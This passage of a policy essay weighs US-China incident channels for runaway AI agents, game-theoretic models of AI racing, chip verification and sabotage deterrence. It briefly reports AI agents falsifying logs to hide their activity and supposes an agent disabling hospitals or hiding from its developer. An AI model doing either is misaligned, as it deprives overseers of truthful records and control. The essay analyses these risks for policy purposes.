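The company can cut the agent off from its model without either government's help, but Chinese engineers would still need the warning to clean up after the agent. The company could call the hospitals directly, but staff there might reasonably take the caller for a criminal. A line between technical staff would be better. Zhao says in Mishra's interview that something similar already exists for space, where the American military can warn its Chinese counterpart of an imminent satellite collision without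 going through the foreign ministry or the embassies.

Chinese officials might still suspect a cover story. Suppose that they start with a 30% suspicion that the American government attacked the hospitals deliberately. They expect it to send an apology after 80% of accidents, but also after 60% of attacks, since an apology costs nothing. After a bare apology, the chance of an attack is still:

0.30 × 0.60 ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 24%

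A more detailed message would lower suspicion further. If it listed the stolen passwords and the exact times of the break-in, Chinese engineers could compare them with the hospitals' own records. If an attacker would share that much only 10% of the time, the suspicion would fall to about 5%. A working channel would also make silence more suspicious than it is now. With the original numbers, hearing nothing would raise the suspicion from 30% to 46%.

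Otherwise good evidence may be unreliable if an AI agent has tampered with it. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the agent in the hospitals had done the same, an honest American account might contradict the Chinese records and look like a lie.

The details that make the message believable would also show China what the American model can do, how poorly its developer was monitoring it, and which software flaw it used. American hospitals might have the same flaw, so a hostile official could use the warning as instructions for an attack. A Chinese reply would show American officials how well the Chinese hospitals were protected. The United States could reduce its own risk by first sharing only what the engineers need to restore the network, and by warning its own hospitals at the same time.

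If a Chinese AI agent disabled American hospitals, China would probably take longer to send the warning. Its reporting rules probably would not cover the company whose agent did the damage, and Chinese officials would need permission from their superiors to admit a failure to Washington. American negotiators therefore have good reason to ask for a procedure that lets Chinese technical staff send a first notice without waiting for approval.

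### When a channel can help

An incident channel is most useful against loss of control. In the hospital example, neither government intended the harm, and both would want it to stop. A message can prevent retaliation for an attack that nobody ordered, much as Johnson's message about the *Liberty* may have prevented a misunderstanding in 1967. The channel is less useful when an AI system is hiding from its own developer, because neither government would know there was anything to report.

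A government that knows of misuse by a private group or person can also warn another government. The information often comes from spies or intercepted calls, so a detailed warning could expose the source, but a vague one is easier to dismiss. In March 2024 the United States told Russia that Islamic State was planning an attack in Moscow. President Putin publicly called Western warnings blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there. If terrorists had stolen an AI model, the two governments could tell each other what it could do and ask cloud companies to look for it. If the terrorists were using an open-weight model, a warning could help hospitals and laboratories prepare, but governments could not get the model back.

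A channel offers very little protection against misuse by those who govern. A leader who uses AI against his own people has no reason to report it to a foreign rival. He could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The 2020 call is a partial exception, because Chinese commanders feared what Trump might do and Milley, rather than Trump, reassured them. Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." He knew to call partly because unofficial contacts between the two countries had passed on the Chinese fears. But a president who meant to attack could have ordered Milley not to call.

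## When talking to a rival changes what it does

Milley's call in 2020 could clear up a misunderstanding because Washington was not planning an attack. If it had been, the United States and China would have had a conflict of interest, and an honest conversation would only have confirmed it. Two governments deciding how fast to develop AI may have either problem. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps to tell them apart.

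### Two games

Suppose two states each choose whether to race to develop AI or to restrain their development, which means stopping whenever a model looks unsafe. Neither knows what the other will choose. The invented numbers below measure how good each result is for a state by its own standards.

| What happens | Payoff to the state in a trust dilemma | Payoff to the state in a prisoner's dilemma |
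|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It races and its rival restrains | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, both states like mutual restraint best, even better than winning. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint pays 4*p* on average, and racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when:

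4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* > 2/3

If two states each think there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, both will race, although both would prefer that neither did. If a conversation raises their estimates to 70%, each state does better by holding back.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if a state believes its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, from racing and 4*p* from restraint. Racing is better for every value of *p*. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by keeping its word. Both states can see this, so neither has reason to believe the other's promise of restraint.

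### Whether to believe a promise

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk may fail even in the trust dilemma. A state that plans to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if the rival races too, so it would promise restraint just as an honest state would. If both send the same message, the listener learns nothing from it and should keep its probability estimate at 60%.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) take up this objection in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. They call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if only a speaker who means it would want the listener to believe it. A promise of restraint is self-committing but not self-signaling in the trust dilemma, and neither in the prisoner's dilemma.

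Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has merit but suspect that talk will still "do a good deal" to bring about cooperation. One reason to agree with them is that a state in the trust dilemma would race only because it expected its rival to race. If it thinks its promise has convinced the rival, it no longer has a reason to race, because it gets 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it.

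Charness (2000) tested the disagreement in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, an experiment with 252 people in Barcelona who played for small sums. One version of his trust dilemma had the same two-thirds threshold as the one above. Without messages, both players cooperated in 21% of rounds. When one player could first write down what they intended to do, 112 of 120 promised to cooperate, and in 100 of those rounds both players did. In a prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 players promised to cooperate, but only seven kept the promise.

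Charness then changed the order in a trust dilemma, so that the sender chose an action before writing the message and the other player knew this. Most senders still promised cooperation, but only 57% of those who promised it had chosen to cooperate. Groups ranged from cooperating almost every time to almost never.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) got less encouraging results in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* They found that agreements are fragile when each player wants the other to cooperate whatever they plan to do themselves. Charness reports that their players cooperated 42% of the time with messages and 19% without. In their experiment, both players sent messages at the same time. When Charness repeated it with only one player sending a message, players cooperated about 90% of the time, but he could not say how much of the difference came from the change in messaging and how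 much from having different participants.

The order of choosing and writing seems likely to matter for governments too, although students risking a few dollars are a poor model of governments that fear for their survival. A government that has already started a secret crash programme is like the player who chose before writing, and its rival has good reason to discount what it says. Talks about restraint are therefore more useful before either side has committed to racing.

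### How verification changes the prisoner's dilemma

Verification is any means by which one state can confirm that another does what it has promised. Suppose that it catches a racer with probability *d*, and that a restrained rival then makes the racer pay a cost of 2, perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips. Racing against a restrained rival now pays 5 − 2*d* on average. Restraint is the best answer to restraint when:

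4 > 5 − 2*d*, so *d* > 1/2

States still need to trust each other even with verification. If inspectors caught every racer, the 5 in the table would become a 3, and the prisoner's dilemma would become the trust dilemma. Each state would need to be two-thirds sure that the other wouldn't race. If inspectors caught three racers in four, each would need to be 80% sure. Talk is useless in the prisoner's dilemma, but with verification it could give each state the confidence it lacks.

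The required probability of detection also depends on the penalty and the prize. With a penalty of 4, a one-in-four chance is enough. But if a state thinks that winning is worth 10, a penalty of 2 won't deter it even if detection is certain. Leaders who believe that the winner will dominate the world may value winning that highly, and then inspectors have to catch the racer early enough for somebody to stop it. The Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors.

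### Which game the United States and China are playing

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous. Similarly, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, is more pessimistic. It argues that armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, such as hacking, so they will not give them up on a promise.

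Much of this disagreement depends on how likely a racer is to lose control of what it builds. Suppose winning is worth 5 if the winner stays in control and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is *q*, racing against a restrained rival is worth 5(1 − *q*), which is less than 4 once *q* exceeds 20%. A government that put the risk at 10% would still race. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, who would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

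Evidence about the danger could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. But a racing state has reason to warn its rival that AI is dangerous whether or not that is true, because the warning might frighten the rival into stopping. Test results that the rival's own engineers can reproduce would be more persuasive than speeches.

In 2026, American officials talked mostly about winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. On 16 November his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Bessent had pushed for such a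 measure for months, but Trump's courtship of Xi had delayed it, as had advisers who disliked commercial warfare, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

Bessent seems to think that the United States and China risk misunderstanding each other and also have some conflicting interests. He said on 10 November that the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that their interests "will not always coincide". The Straits Times reported that after the summit he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

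Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced the chip rule. Two days later, its otherwise cooperative account of the summit did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could start a race that Washington says is already under way. But China would benefit from looking restrained whatever its intentions, because that would strengthen its case against the chip controls. Neither government is known to have promised the other that it would slow down.

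These actions don't show which game the two states are in, because a state that expects its rival to race will race in either one. The chip controls could come from a government that wants to dominate or from one that is afraid of being dominated. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what Washington would do if it were certain that China had stopped. Trump's remarks suggest that it would carry on, which makes the pace of development look like a prisoner's dilemma from the American side. American payoffs of that kind are enough to prevent cooperation even if China has trust-dilemma payoffs, because China would gain nothing by holding back against a rival that is certain to race.

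Warnings about terrorists or runaway agents have better prospects, since neither government gains from the harm those actors cause. Neither game covers a government's misuse of AI against its own people, since two states could keep every promise to each other and still misuse AI in this way.

### What inspectors could measure

An agreement to limit AI development would need inspectors who could tell whether a state was keeping to it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide their work into watching the chips in declared data centres, following new chips as they leave the factory, and finding chips that somebody has hidden. (A GPU is the kind of chip that trains most AI models.)

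New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Three firms make the special memory they use. If these companies cooperated, inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a data centre.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings for only 15%, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources, so spy agencies can presumably do better.

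Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than ten megawatts, mainly by its cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or one in every 2,000 of the world's stock. Inspectors who had located 99.9% of all chips could still have missed enough for two such sites. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, in about two months:

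2 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 5,000,000 seconds, or 58 days

GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026, so a hidden site of this size would not win a race today. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors will fail first at finding hidden chips, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and few people know about them.

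Training runs are the hardest thing for inspectors to check at a site they can enter. Inspectors can measure the site's power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it is hard to tell what kind of work chips are doing when their owner wants to mislead, and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. It recommends starting early on several tools, including data centres that both sides trust and chips that can run a finished model but not train a new one.

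Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors already have the technical means to control declared sites and track new chips. Their confidence rests partly on last resorts, such as cutting the power to a data centre or halting chip production. They don't consider law, commerce and sovereignty, which account for most of the difficulty. Neither the United States nor China would readily let foreigners switch off its best data centres, and the less drastic tools that might make this unnecessary still need development.

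Nobody has measured *d* for AI. It is probably well above one half for a very large new data centre, but it could easily be lower for a modest hidden site or a forbidden training run inside a permitted site. The two governments could therefore start with an agreement on the largest projects, but they would need to improve inspections faster than developers reduced the number of chips a project needs. Chip controls may make this harder. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own, and American manufacturers' records would not help count Chinese-made chips.

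### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would add a threat of force. If one state builds superintelligence and controls it, they argue, it can dominate the others, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals therefore have a strong motive to wreck the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and claim that it already exists by default. Their ladder of possible attacks runs roughly as follows:

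1. Spying on the developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

In the prisoner's dilemma, sabotage lowers the payoff from racing. Suppose a successful attack leaves the racer with 1 instead of 5. If the attack succeeds with probability *s*, racing against a restrained rival has an expected payoff of 5 − 4*s*, so restraint, with a payoff of 4, is better once *s* exceeds one in four. But the threat of sabotage only deters a racer that knows about it and believes it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to attack "must be common knowledge", so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They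 want states to agree on the steps of the escalation ladder in advance.

One objection is that a racing state would protect its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that spies and hackers could still get in. They also want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. This reply is convincing for one enormous data centre but less so for a training run spread over many small ones.

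Even if the targets remain vulnerable, the victim may misread the attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that states may disagree about who is ahead in AI, and that fear of a shifting balance could make them quick to attack in a crisis. An escalation ladder agreed in advance and data centres far from cities, both of which *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, would reduce this danger. But an American official who wanted to explain that an attack was limited would have to reach Chinese leaders during a crisis, when they have been least willing to answer the telephone.

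Secret sabotage may also fail as a warning. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives saboteurs cover and lowers the risk of retaliation. But a victim that blames a software fault doesn't know it has been warned, and may simply start again. An open attack is a much clearer warning, but it is correspondingly more dangerous.

Saboteurs might also hit the wrong target, since the same data centre can train a dangerous model and run an ordinary chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, and suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. This is reasonable, but it means deterrence needs much of the same verification as a treaty.

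The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state considering sabotage has to guess when a rival's research has become intolerable. If it acts too early, it appears to be attacking a company without provocation, and if it waits too long, the sabotage is useless. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying will usually show when to act, because a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program can expose most AI companies. Yet they also want companies to guard their models better against terrorists and thieves, and many of the same precautions would keep out a rival state's spies.

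It is plausible that a frightened government would consider sabotage, and that this already makes an open bid for dominance riskier. It is much less certain that the threat would keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and see it partly as a way to push states towards inspections. They propose dealing with terrorists separately, by keeping advanced chips and models out of their hands.

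### What three leaders said about nuclear war

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments published similar versions of the text. The declaration set no date for the dialogue, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the declaration does not mention it.

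The declaration is cheap talk in Farrell and Rabin's sense. It is not self-signaling, because a leader planning a nuclear attack would sign it too. But all three countries would lose a nuclear war, so their situation is closer to the trust dilemma, where even cheap talk can help by reassuring each side. The declaration's value depends mainly on what the three governments do next.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same sentence in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to create the conditions for the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and the 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. Both treaties let each side inspect the other's bases. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the sentence in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin raised the alert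 level of his nuclear forces.

In 2026 the three governments moved away from arms control. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February. Gulf News reports that Xi called at the summit for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, and China refuses to discuss three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, discussing the year's meetings between Trump and Xi, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without a president. That is a sensible test for those meetings, and it would suit this declaration as well.
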